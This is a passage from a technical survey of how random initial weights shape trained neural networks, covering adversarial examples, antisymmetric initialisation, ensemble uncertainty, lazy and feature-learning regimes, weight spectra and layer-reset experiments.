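Training leaves this difference exactly as the random draw made it.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, used the frozen components to explain adversarial examples, inputs that a small deliberate change causes a network to misclassify. They considered two classes and data that occupy only d − ℓ of the d input dimensions. The initial weights have variance 1/d, and only the first layer trains. At an input where k of the m neurons are on, the output's gradient in the ℓ unused dimensions has length at least

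√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16). Suppose d is 10,000, half the dimensions are unused and half the neurons are on. The gradient is then at least 0.35. If it stayed constant, a movement of length 14 would cancel an output of 5, while an input with coordinates of order 1 has length about 100. Such a movement carries no information about the classes, since no training example of either class differs from another in that direction.

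Melamed and colleagues construct an adversarial example explicitly, because a large gradient does not prove that one exists when ReLU gates can flip as the input moves. To lower a positive output, they add up the frozen components of all neurons with negative output weights and subtract those of all neurons with positive output weights. Moving the input along this vector raises the weighted sums of the first group and lowers those of the second. The direction is the same, up to sign, for every input in the data's subspace, and only the distance varies.

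That proof requires the number of unused dimensions, ℓ, to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which is far more than the number of neurons. With 100 neurons and 100,000 input dimensions, about 66,000 must be unused. If a quarter of the neurons are on and have the sign that the proof relies on, moving the input by at most 56 can then change the sign of an output of 1, where the input's length is about 316. Melamed and colleagues consider the requirement a limitation of their technique, but as it stands the construction does not cover very wide networks. The gradient bound does not have this restriction.

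Their experiments support the explanation more directly. They trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions. They measured how far an attack had to move each of 200 inputs to change its class. Dividing the first layer's initial weights by a larger factor increased this distance for attacks in the unused dimensions and for unrestricted attacks, but hardly changed it for attacks confined to the data's own dimensions. One would expect this if untrained weights cause the weakness.

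Real images only approximately fit the assumption. In the full MNIST data, 153 of 784 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 do. Gradients in the remaining directions are small but mostly not zero, so training still changes the weights there, but slowly.

The exact statement also fails for Adam, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. With a single training input (0.6, 0.8), plain gradient descent moves the weights along that vector. Adam's first step changes both coordinates by the same amount, the learning rate η, so it moves the weights along (1, 1) or in the opposite direction. This step moves them 1.4η along the training input and 0.2η at right angles to it. The statement still holds exactly for a coordinate that is zero in every training input, such as a pixel that is always black, because its gradient is zero and Adam doesn't change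 its weights. In other directions Adam does change the weights, but not in a way designed to cancel their initial values, so much of the random response may well remain. Weight decay does shrink it, as Melamed and colleagues also proved.

### Removing the initial function

Making all the initial weights small reduces f_0, but it also shrinks the kernel, which slows training and can take the network out of the lazy regime. Zhang and colleagues proposed antisymmetric initialisation instead. It uses two copies of the network with identical initial weights and outputs their difference:

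f(x) = [f_A(x) − f_B(x)] / √2.

The output starts at zero for every input. The two copies receive opposite gradients and move apart as soon as training begins. Each contributes half the original kernel, so the pair has the same kernel as the original network, and the only change to the trained function is the removal of the part of the initial function that would have survived. The pair needs twice as many weights and twice the computation, both in training and in use.

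An older method, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Chizat and Bach, duplicates only the last hidden layer and gives the duplicates opposite output weights. This also sets f_0 to zero, but the gradients passed back to the earlier layers cancel, so those layers contribute nothing to the initial kernel, while the contributions of the last two layers of weights double.

In the sin(4x) experiment, the loss fell much faster with antisymmetric initialisation than without it. A control network of the same doubled size, with independent random weights in both halves, did not show this speed-up, so the extra neurons were not the cause. The method also helped outside the lazy regime. With four hidden layers of 400 neurons, Adam and cross-entropy, the antisymmetric network exceeded 90 per cent training and test accuracy on MNIST after one pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues note that the advantage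 is greatest early in training, because ordinary training gradually removes much of f_0.

Another remedy keeps a single trainable network and subtracts its initial output. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks*, train

f(x; W) − f(x; W_0) + m(x),

where m is any function that one wants as the starting point, such as zero. In the infinite-width limit the result no longer depends on the random draw. The method has to store W_0 alongside W, which doubles the memory for weights, and run the initial network once more for each prediction. It needs no gradients through the initial network, so it costs less than training two. The subtraction must be in place during training. Subtracting f_0 from an ordinary network afterwards would spoil the fit, because the result would miss each target by f_0(x_i).

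Bell and colleagues set the output weights to zero to get a constant starting output, but in the lazy limit this changes what the network learns. With zero output weights, no gradient reaches the hidden layers at the start, and in a very wide network the output weights stay so small that effectively only the last layer trains. The kernel then becomes the covariance C. In the one-example problem, the learned part rises from 0.47 to 0.61 at 60 degrees and from 0.16 to 0.32 at a right angle. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues call this approach tempting but futile if the aim is to keep the NTK.

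Finally, one can train several networks from different random draws and average their outputs. The learned part is the same in all of them, while the standard deviation of the averaged surviving part falls as one over the square root of the number of networks. At 60 degrees, it takes about 146 networks to reduce this standard deviation to a tenth of the learned part.

### The spread between networks as a measure of uncertainty

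The differences between the networks, which averaging removes, can be used to measure how uncertain a prediction is, because they are zero at the training inputs and grow with distance from them. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different initial weights and takes the variance of their outputs at x as the uncertainty there. In the lazy limit, this is the variance of the surviving part of the initial function.

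Bayesian regression gives a standard for comparison. It starts from a distribution over functions, the prior, and conditions it on the data to obtain the posterior. If the prior is a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance k, and the targets contain no noise, the posterior has

mean k(x, X) k⁻¹ y and variance k(x, x) − k(x, X) k⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here k without arguments is again the matrix for the training inputs. The average of the lazy networks is the posterior mean for k = K. Their variance generally differs from the posterior variance, because f_0 has covariance C while training corrects it with the kernel K. Lee and colleagues had observed that trained wide networks are draws from a Gaussian process but not from the posterior of any probabilistic model. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues reached the same conclusion for training with a penalty of ½β‖W − W_0‖².

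The exception is a network that starts with random output weights and trains only those weights. K then equals C, and each trained network is an exact draw from the posterior.

When both layers train, the mismatch between the ensemble and the posterior can be large. At 60 degrees in the one-example problem, the standard deviation is 0.57 across the networks and 0.88 under the posterior with the NTK as its prior covariance. One degree from the training input, the values are 0.012 and 0.076, so the ensemble is much more confident than this posterior close to the data. The ensemble isn't necessarily wrong, since the NTK prior may describe the problem poorly, but its variance can't be justified as the variance of this posterior.

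The penalty with β corresponds to assuming noise of variance β in the targets. It also lets part of f_0 survive at the training inputs. With one example and β = 0.1, the surviving fraction is β/(1 + β), or 9 per cent.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure the surviving part without an ensemble. Random network distillation trains one network to imitate another that has random, fixed weights, and uses the squared error as a sign of unfamiliar inputs. The initial error is the difference between two independent initial functions. Training removes this difference at the training inputs, but part of it survives elsewhere. In the infinite-width limit, half the average square of the surviving part equals the variance of a deep ensemble.

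Zanger and colleagues also correct the mismatch with the posterior. They replace the fixed network with a random function whose covariance is the part of the NTK that comes from all layers except the last. The imitating network's f_0 supplies the last layer's part, so the initial error has covariance K. After training, the error's variance equals the posterior variance. They trained networks on ten points in three dimensions, and the gap between distillation errors and ensemble variances fell sharply as the width increased.

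In both methods, the uncertainty does not depend on the targets, because it comes from the part of the initial function that survives training. Multiplying every label by ten would multiply the learned part by ten and leave the spread between networks unchanged. The spread is therefore a sensible estimate of uncertainty only if the initial scale suits the size of the unknown function, and label noise needs separate treatment. The derivation also assumes a fixed kernel, and Zanger and colleagues leave open what happens at finite width, when the hidden layers learn features.

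Some evidence suggests that the infinite-width theory remains useful for finite networks. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn, 2025) studied how the test loss varies between random draws on MNIST, CIFAR and a particle-physics task. Its results suggest that the theory can approximate the standard deviation of the loss relative to its mean.

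Other methods obtain the posterior variance without relying on the spread of f_0. *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024) estimates it by training a small number of additional predictors. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) linearises a trained network and trains an ensemble of the linearised versions. *AdaptNTK* (2026), which deals with models of the forces between atoms, also uses the finite, trained network and takes its tangent kernel as the covariance of a Gaussian process. A kernel computed after training includes any features the hidden layers have learned, which the variance of f_0 cannot reflect.

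## Which settings let the updates take over, and are practical networks lazy?

Training is lazy if the network fits its data before its gradients have changed much. Large width can make training lazy, but Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the underlying cause is the scale of the output, and that a network of any width can be lazy. By the same reasoning, a very wide network can leave the lazy regime if its output or initial weights are small enough, or if its training steps are large enough.

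### The scale of the output

Chizat and colleagues compare two effects of one small gradient step: the fraction by which the loss falls, and the fraction by which the gradient of the output changes. Training is lazy if the loss falls by a much larger fraction. With the squared loss, this holds whenever

κ = (distance to target) × (curvature) / (gradient size)²

is much smaller than 1. The distance is between the initial outputs and the targets, and the curvature is the size of the output's second derivatives with respect to the weights.

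Multiplying the output by a number α multiplies both the gradient and the curvature by α. The curvature divided by the squared gradient therefore shrinks like 1/α, and so does κ, as long as the distance to the target stays bounded.

A single ReLU neuron shows this. Its output at the input x = 1 is a · ReLU(wx), and both weights start at 1. Suppose we train α(aw − 1) towards a target of 1, where the −1 removes the initial output. With α = 1, κ is 0.5 and both weights grow from 1 to 1.41. The linearised split gives 0.83 instead of the true output of 1. With α = 100, κ is 0.005, the weights grow only to 1.005, and the linearised split gives 0.998.

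Without the −1, the neuron with α = 100 would start at an output of 100. To bring the output down to 1, both weights would have to fall from 1 to 0.1, and κ would be about 0.5 again. The initial function f_0 must therefore be kept small when α is large, because otherwise the multiplier increases the distance to the target as fast as it reduces the rest of κ. Chizat and colleagues either subtract f_0 or start with pairs of neurons whose outputs cancel.

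Wide networks need this precaution less. For a two-layer network with the factor m^(−s) in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues' bound on κ is of order

m^(−1/2) + m^(s−1).

The m^(−1/2) comes from f_0 and is small in any wide network, because the random initial terms mostly cancel. The m^(s−1) comes from the target and vanishes with width only if s is below 1. (The theory assumes a smooth model, so for ReLU it is a guide and not a proof.)

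Chizat and colleagues then tested how well lazy networks perform by training widened versions of two standard convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Setting α to 10⁷ made the networks lazy, with an average of 100 per cent of the ReLU gates in the same state after training as before.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
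| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Some of the 28-point gap in test accuracy is a failure of optimisation, because the lazy networks also failed to fit their training data, which a model with so many weights should be able to do. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's eigenvalues, a few of which are much larger than the rest, so most error patterns shrink very slowly. They also list an earlier method that reaches 84.2 per cent without feature learning, by fitting a linear model to fixed random features. That is 22.5 points above the lazy VGG-11 and 5.5 below the standard one.

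In a smaller, cleaner experiment, three ReLU neurons generated the targets from inputs with 100 coordinates, and a network of 50 neurons was trained on 1,000 examples. With larger initial weights, the test loss was higher, until it levelled off at the loss of the linearised model. The lazy networks still did worse when training was stopped at the best moment.

### The size of the initial weights

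In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every initial weight by λ > 0 multiplies the output by λ^L. Large initial weights therefore act like a large α. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) solved a model that shows the whole transition between the kernel and rich regimes.

The model is linear in its input, f(x) = Σ_i b_i x_i, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares, b_i = p_i² − q_i². All the p_i and q_i start at the same value c, so f_0 is zero for every c. Under continuous gradient descent, the trained coefficients are b_i = 2c² sinh(s_i), where s_i is a weighted sum of the training inputs' ith coordinates.

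Infinitely many pairs of coefficients exactly fit a single training example, x = (2, 1) with target 2, and c determines which pair training reaches.

| Initial weight c | b_1 | b_2 | Growth of p_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.8 times |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 100 times |

For very large c the solution tends to (0.8, 0.4), the kernel solution, which has the smallest sum of squares. As c goes to zero it tends to (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. No kernel would minimise that sum in general. The two limits differ because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its size, so the gap between the coordinate with the larger input and the other one widens during training. It widens more when the weights start small, because they have further to grow.

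This matters most when few of the inputs are relevant. If r out of d coordinates affect the target, training from small initial weights requires on the order of r log d examples, while the kernel solution requires on the order of d. Small initial weights also slow training, because the gradient vanishes when all weights are zero. In this model, c may also need to be exponentially small to get close to the limit, although versions with three or more layers get close at much larger values of c.

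Woodworth and colleagues also studied width, using a product of two matrices with k columns each. The transition depends on σ√k, where σ is the size of the initial output. A wide model can therefore be lazy even as its initial output goes to zero, provided that σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√k. They proved this for a restricted class of measurements and tested it by filling in a 10 × 10 matrix from 60 of its entries. When σ√k was large, the 40 missing entries stayed at their initial values. When σ√k was small, training recovered the true matrix.

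They trained ReLU networks with 5,000 hidden neurons on MNIST, setting the initial weights by the √(2/n) rule of He and colleagues and then multiplying them all by a constant. The test error was about 1.4 per cent for multipliers up to 2 and about 2.4 per cent for multipliers of 50 and above, close to the 2.7 per cent from training only the output layer. All the networks fitted the training data perfectly. In each of their ReLU experiments, the standard initialisation was just outside the kernel regime.

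### A phase diagram for two-layer ReLU networks

The two layers need not start at the same scale. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, let the output weights start with standard deviation β_1 and the input weights with β_2, and divide the output by a factor A. Under continuous gradient descent on the squared loss, two combinations of these settings determine everything except the speed of training:

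β_1β_2 / A = m^(−γ) and β_1 / β_2 = m^(−γ′).

A larger γ means a smaller output, and a larger γ′ means output weights that start smaller relative to the input weights. As the width m goes to infinity, Luo and colleagues find three regimes:

- Linear, if γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1. The relative change in the input weights goes to zero.
- Condensed, if γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1. The relative change goes to infinity.
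- Critical, on the boundary between them. The relative change is of order 1.

| Initialisation | γ | γ′ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and LeCun | ½ | ½ | Linear |
| NTK | ½ | 0 | Linear |
| Xavier | 1 | 0 | Critical |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0 | Critical |

LeCun's rule differs from that of He and colleagues only by a constant factor. Xavier initialisation also depends on the number of outputs from each layer, so the input weights also shrink as the width grows.

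The boundary at γ = 1 follows from a rough calculation. If all m neurons contributed to the output with the same sign and their weights kept their initial size, they could produce an output of order m^(1−γ). For γ below 1, this is more than enough to fit the targets, so small changes to the weights suffice. For γ above 1, the output would be too small, so some weights must grow.

The updates can dominate the output weights instead of the input weights. In a ReLU network under continuous training, a_r² − ‖w_r‖² stays constant for every neuron r. An output weight that starts much smaller than its input weights can therefore grow many times over before the input weights change by a noticeable fraction. This raises the possible output to order m^(1−γ+γ′), which is enough if γ′ > γ − 1. In that part of the linear regime, the hidden layer can stay almost at its random initialisation while training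 learns only a new readout of its neurons.

When the two layers have equal scales, γ is the exponent s used earlier. For γ between ½ and 1, both f_0 and the relative movement of the neurons shrink to zero as the width grows, so the initial function can disappear from the output without the hidden layer having learned anything.

Luo and colleagues checked the boundary on four points of a one-dimensional function, with up to 40,000 neurons, and on MNIST. In both cases, the input weights' movement grew or shrank with width roughly where the theory predicts. In the condensed regime, the neurons that contributed most to the output lined up in a few directions, and the fitted curve was close to straight segments between the points. The theorem for this regime shows that the weights grow, assuming that training fits the data, but the alignment is an experimental finding.

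The diagram covers small steps and the squared loss, so it doesn't rule out feature learning in standard networks trained at the large learning rates that are usable with cross-entropy.

### Width and output scale together

For deeper networks, the best evidence on which settings let the updates take over comes from experiments. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019) trained α[f(x; W) − f(x; W_0)] at many widths n, varying α over 11 orders of magnitude. Most of their networks had three hidden layers and used Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The task was to sort 10,000 pictures of clothes into two groups.

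The product of the multiplier α and the square root of the width n determined the regime. When the kernel's relative change during training was plotted against α√n, the curves for different widths coincided, and the change became comparable to the initial kernel at α of order 1/√n. A network four times as wide therefore needs half the multiplier to stay in the same regime. Widening a network at fixed α eventually makes it lazy, so if learned features help on the task, test error can be lowest at some finite width.

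Whether feature learning helped depended on the architecture and the data. Fully connected networks did better in the lazy regime on MNIST, handwritten letters, images of clothes and CIFAR-10, but slightly better with feature learning on MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, while neither regime was clearly better for it on images of clothes. Geiger and colleagues describe later work on MNIST in which a tenfold increase in data cut a convolutional network's error by a factor of 3.2 with feature learning and 2.2 without.

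The fully connected results seem to contradict Woodworth and colleagues, who found lazy training worse on MNIST. But Geiger and colleagues sorted digits into two arbitrary groups using 10,000 examples, whereas Woodworth and colleagues used ten classes and 60,000 examples. The treatment of f_0 may also matter. Geiger and colleagues subtracted it, while Woodworth and colleagues apparently left it in for MNIST, where multiplying both layers by 50 makes it 2,500 times as large. Some of the extra error they measured could come from f_0 rather than from the lack of learned features.

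Geiger and colleagues also froze the kernel of a fully trained network and used it to learn the same task from scratch. The test error was essentially the same as the network's, so by the end of training the kernel contained what the network had learned about the task.

### One large step

A single gradient step can be enough to leave the lazy regime. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer network that takes one gradient step on its input weights and then fits its output weights to fresh data by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The width N, the input dimension d and the number of examples grow in proportion. The inputs x are Gaussian, and the target is a nonlinear function of one hidden direction v, such as tanh(v · x).

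The gradient in this setting is close to a rank-one matrix whose input direction is a noisy estimate of v. The step therefore adds roughly a multiple of v · x to each neuron's weighted sum. The size of that multiple determines what the network can do with it.

With a learning rate of order 1, each weighted sum shifts by only about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. The nonlinearity is nearly linear over such a small range, so the neurons gain little more than a linear function of v · x. Ba and colleagues proved that the step always improves on the random features, but that the result can't beat the best linear model of the inputs. This holds even though the update's spectral norm is comparable to that of the initial weights.

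A learning rate of order √N shifts each weighted sum by order 1 and makes the update comparable to the initial weights in Frobenius norm too. The activation function acts nonlinearly on a shift of this size, so the neurons can represent nonlinear functions of v · x. For some targets, including tanh(v · x) learned with tanh neurons, the network outperforms a broad class of fixed kernels, given enough examples per input coordinate. Neither these kernels nor the random features can do better than a linear model in this setting.

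The advantage is proved only for certain pairs of target and nonlinearity. The theorems assume smooth nonlinearities, which excludes ReLU, and a second set of data for the output weights. Ba and colleagues also expect several small steps to eventually break the linear limit, so a small learning rate delays feature learning but does not necessarily prevent it.

### Do frozen kernels describe practical networks?

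People who think lazy training misses what makes neural networks work cite two kinds of evidence. The first is the accuracy gap that Chizat and colleagues measured, which, for the reasons given above, is smaller than it looks. The second is that a lazy network's hidden layers learn nothing reusable. Yang and Hu trained word representations in the infinite-width limit and tested them on word analogies. The representations scored well above zero under muP but close to zero in the lazy limit, because there they were still random.

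Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, replies that an infinitely wide network doesn't need to learn features, because its random neurons already include every possible feature and training the output weights is enough to select the useful ones. Increasing the output weights of neurons already in a region of weight space has the same effect as moving other neurons into that region.

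This argument is correct about which functions the network can represent, but at finite width it can require a very large number of neurons. Suppose each neuron's weights start as a standard Gaussian and training would shift them all by a distance of 5 in the same direction. The reweighting factor that imitates this shift has a mean square of e²⁵, so a random sample would need tens of billions of neurons to reproduce the shift reliably.

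The argument also needs gradient descent to find the right output weights from limited data. Sernau points out that any change that lowers the loss shows up in the gradient of the output weights, so training doesn't get stuck. That guarantees progress on the training data, but many functions fit the same data. Woodworth and colleagues' model can represent the same functions and fits the example perfectly at every value of c, but the solution it reaches depends on c. Ba and colleagues' limit also covers the kind of kernel that infinitely many frozen neurons produce, so in their setting the useful features exist but the kernel still can't pick them out.

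Sernau attributes kernels' poor results to the optimiser instead. Kernel theory usually assumes plain gradient descent, while practical networks use Adam, so Sernau derives a kernel for a slightly modified Adam. In a six-layer Transformer trained on web text, feed-forward blocks with the usual kernel did worse than ordinary blocks with a frozen first layer. Blocks with the new kernel closely matched the blocks with a frozen first layer.

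This is good evidence that the optimiser explains part of the gap. It doesn't show that features are unnecessary, because the new kernel matched the frozen blocks, and Sernau left open whether it would match fully trained ones at large width. The experiment also replaced only the feed-forward blocks. With the squared loss and a zero start, both versions produce a weighted sum of the kernel functions K(x, x_i). If the kernel matrix is invertible, only one such sum fits all the training data, so the modified Adam may converge faster, but it converges to the same function.

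St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, raise a different objection, that lazy networks do change their hidden layers when each layer is considered as a whole. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and found that the last hidden layer's activations moved a distance of 4.9 at a width of 10,000 and 10.6 at 30,000.

However, the lazy theory predicts a length that doesn't vanish. If each of n activations changes by order 1/√n, the whole change has a length of order 1, while the layer's activations have a length of order √n, so the ratio of the two vanishes as n grows. Dividing the measured lengths by √n gives a typical change per neuron of 0.049 at the smaller width and 0.061 at the larger, where lazy training should have reduced it to about 0.028. The increase suggests that these networks were not training lazily, though two widths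 are too few to settle it.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden activations almost surely changes during training, even at infinite width. By the same counting, the inner product is of order n and its change is of order 1. The kernel is the inner product divided by n, so it stays constant in the limit.

They object, more fairly, that Yang and Hu's analysis of word representations used a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, in which different words start with uncorrelated activations. With two ReLU layers, the activations for different words are correlated from the start. But each word enters as a vector with a single 1, so the vectors for any two words are at right angles. In a very wide random network, every pair of words then has the same correlation, so the initial correlations don't show which words are similar.

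The recent measurements of learning rates and alignment also make it hard to describe practical networks as lazy. The large learning rates that often work best with cross-entropy let hidden layers keep learning as width grows. With the weaker alignment that Shigida and colleagues measured, this learning would fade with width under muP, but much more slowly than in the lazy regime. A frozen kernel accurately models networks deliberately made lazy, and it can work better than training a fully connected network on a small dataset. For other networks, a kernel is more useful when computed after training, as in Geiger and colleagues' experiment, but that kernel already depends on the updates.

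## What do the initial weights still do inside a trained network?

The individual weights of a wide network can stay very close to their initial values while its hidden layers learn. One can test what the initial weights still contribute by comparing a trained weight matrix with a purely random one, or by changing part of a trained network and measuring how much worse it performs.

### The bulk of a random matrix

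An n × n matrix maps some set of n perpendicular input directions to n perpendicular output directions and stretches each by its own factor. These factors are its singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes their distribution in a large matrix of independent random entries. With m rows, n columns (m ≤ n) and entries of mean zero and standard deviation σ, nearly all singular values lie between

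σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m).

This continuous band is called the bulk. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix used earlier, whose entries have variance 1/4,096, it runs from 0 to 2.

Now add an update θuvᵀ, where u and v have length 1, point in directions unrelated to the random matrix, and θ is the strength of the update. As long as θ is at most 1, the largest singular value stays at 2. Above 1, it leaves the bulk and moves to

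θ + 1/θ.

An update of strength 2 therefore produces an outlier at 2.5, and an update of strength 3 produces one at 3.33. The other singular values hardly move, because a rank-one update can push only one of them above the rest. This threshold is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

The update in the earlier example has a strength of exactly 1. On the input v, it contributes as much to the output as the whole random matrix does, but it produces no outlier. Updates can therefore be important even when the spectrum has no outliers.

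A matrix can also look mostly random when the updates dominate its response to the data. Suppose the same matrix receives ten updates of strength 3, with perpendicular input directions and perpendicular output directions. Only 10 of its 4,096 singular values leave the bulk, and the sum of its squared entries grows by about 2 per cent. But for an input of length 1 that combines the ten input directions, the updates produce a vector of length 3 and the random matrix produces one of length 1, so the updates supply nine-tenths of the output's squared length.

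This matters only if the layer's input activations point in such directions. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, checked this in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama. They compared each matrix's singular directions with the main directions in which its input activations vary. In one 768-dimensional BERT matrix, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for singular values outside the Marchenko–Pastur band, compared with roughly 0.1 expected by chance. Inside the band, the overlap was much lower.

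The directions inside the band also look random relative to neighbouring matrices. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measured how closely the singular directions of neighbouring feed-forward matrices align in GPT-2 Medium, on a scale where 1 means no systematic alignment. The average over the 24 blocks was 0.96, but the twenty most aligned directions out of 1,024 scored close to 5.

### Outliers that depend on the initial weights

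Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, write a hidden layer's trained weights as the initial matrix plus one rank-one term for every example at every step. Leaving out constants, this is

W_T = W_0 + (1/√n) Σ g φᵀ.

Here φ is the vector of activations entering the layer for one example, and g is the gradient at the layer's output.

The θ + 1/θ formula does not apply to these terms because it assumes that the update is independent of the random matrix. The forward signal passes through W_0, so W_0 affects the gates above it and, through them, g. The gradient for the lower layers passes back through W_0, so W_0 also affects their updates and, through those, the activations φ at later steps.

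This dependence can greatly change the strength an update needs to produce an outlier. In one extreme case, the output direction u is W_0v, so the update strengthens a response the random matrix already has. The threshold then drops from 1 to about 0.41, and an update of strength 1 produces an outlier at 2.31. If u is −W_0v instead, the update first cancels the existing response, and its strength must exceed 2.41 before an outlier appears.

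Lauditi and colleagues use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that describes a very large system through one typical component and a set of averages. They calculate how activations and gradients evolve and depend on W_0, then use the resulting averages to locate the outliers. If the number of examples and steps stays fixed while the width grows, the bulk stays in place and only the outliers move. The predictions matched the outliers in a tanh network with three hidden layers. In the lazy regime, the update's spectral norm shrinks like 1/√n relative to that of W_0, so a wide enough network has no outliers from training.

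Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 under muP showed the same pattern. After 1,000 steps with batches of 128 images, a few singular values had moved out of the bulk, which was otherwise unchanged. Networks of width 256 and 2,048 behaved similarly. Training had added at least 128,000 rank-one terms, far more than the width, so most of them must have pointed in a few shared directions.

On larger tasks the bulk itself changed. Lauditi and colleagues trained a residual network of width 256 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. As the test loss fell, the bulk shifted towards smaller values and developed a tail beyond its upper edge. In GPT-style language models of width 192 to 1,536, trained on 4 billion tokens, the spectra no longer resembled a fixed bulk with a few outliers.

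They suggest that the number of outputs explains the difference. In a linear network, the gradients that reach a hidden layer in one step span at most as many directions as there are outputs. With ten classes they span at most ten directions, while with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens they can span every direction of a layer 768 wide. They solved the case of a linear network after one gradient step, with the numbers of inputs and outputs growing in proportion. When the network is very wide, has as many outputs as inputs, and has a feature-learning strength of 1, the squared singular values of the first layer all start near 1. The step spreads them over the whole range from 1 to 5, so training changes the bulk itself.

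The explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments differed in more than their number of outputs. The CIFAR-10 networks used plain gradient descent, while the others used Adam. The language models also used weight decay, which shrinks the initial weights. Staats and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the number of outputs can't be the only cause. In the Pythia block they examined, the attention query, key and value matrices had large outliers, but the attention-output matrix stayed within the random band, even though all four matrices belong to the same model with the same vocabulary.

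Two independent random matrices of the same size and variance have almost the same singular values. A bulk of singular values that fits the Marchenko–Pastur law therefore shows that a trained matrix resembles some random matrix, but not that it still contains its initial weights.

### A letter drawn into the weights

Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, found a simple way to follow the original numbers. They took ReLU networks with two hidden layers and drew a letter into the matrix between them, by setting to zero every initial weight outside the shape of an "a". The networks then learned to classify about 150,000 images of handwritten symbols into 369 classes. (The initial weights were uniform instead of Gaussian, which makes little difference at these widths.)

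With 512 neurons per layer, the letter was still clearly visible after 1,000 passes through the data. With 256 neurons, the loss fell at first, but training later diverged and the letter disappeared. Training became unstable below a width of about 300. Jesus and colleagues proposed that gradient descent can find good solutions only near its random starting point.

The letter is good evidence that individual initial weights survive training largely unchanged, but it gives little evidence of how much the output depends on them. An aligned update can dominate a layer's response even when its entries are much smaller than the initial weights.

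The proposal about gradient descent is also hard to establish from these runs. All the networks used a learning rate of 0.1, and divergence increases the loss and moves the weights far from their initial values. A smaller learning rate might have kept the narrow networks stable.

### Resetting one layer at a time

A more direct test is to put initial weights back into a trained network. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, replaced one layer's trained weights with either their initial values or fresh random values from the same distribution, and did not retrain the network afterwards.

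In a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its initial weights also reduced accuracy greatly, but resetting any later layer made little difference, even though this undid all of that layer's training.

Both replacements come from the same distribution and have nearly the same spectrum, so the particular random draw is what matters. During training, the other layers adapted to the outputs of specific random neurons. Fresh weights produce equally random outputs, but each neuron now responds to different inputs, so the learned weights in the layers above no longer match the neurons they were trained on. This mismatch shows the effect of the cross terms in which one layer's update acts on another layer's initial weights.

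Resetting a layer's weights to their initial values did less damage in wider networks, and this was clearer on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. How far the weights had moved during training did not predict the damage. This makes sense if the direction of an update matters more than its size.

The result holds for one layer at a time. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset all the layers above the first in a network with five hidden layers, the network no longer worked well. They could reset about half of them at once if they chose them carefully. A layer's update may therefore be dispensable only because the updates in other layers remain.

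Residual networks complicate the test, because their skip connections let the signal bypass a block of layers. Many blocks could even be given fresh random values with little effect on performance. To find out whether random blocks do anything useful, Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained new networks with most blocks frozen at their initial values, and others without those blocks. The table gives the error rates on ImageNet.

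| Network | Fully trained | One block reset, average | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet101 | 32.8% | 33.8% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| ResNet152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

In the two deeper networks, freezing the random blocks gave an error more than five points lower than removing them, so the trained layers could use features that never changed. In ResNet50, however, freezing the blocks gave a higher error than removing them. On CIFAR-10, the two deeper networks had almost the same error whether the blocks were frozen or removed.

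*Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) repeated the resets in speech recognition models. Larger models had more layers that tolerated fresh random weights. Early in training these layers were scattered through the model, and they became clearly distinct from the critical layers only later.

### Removing part of the spectrum

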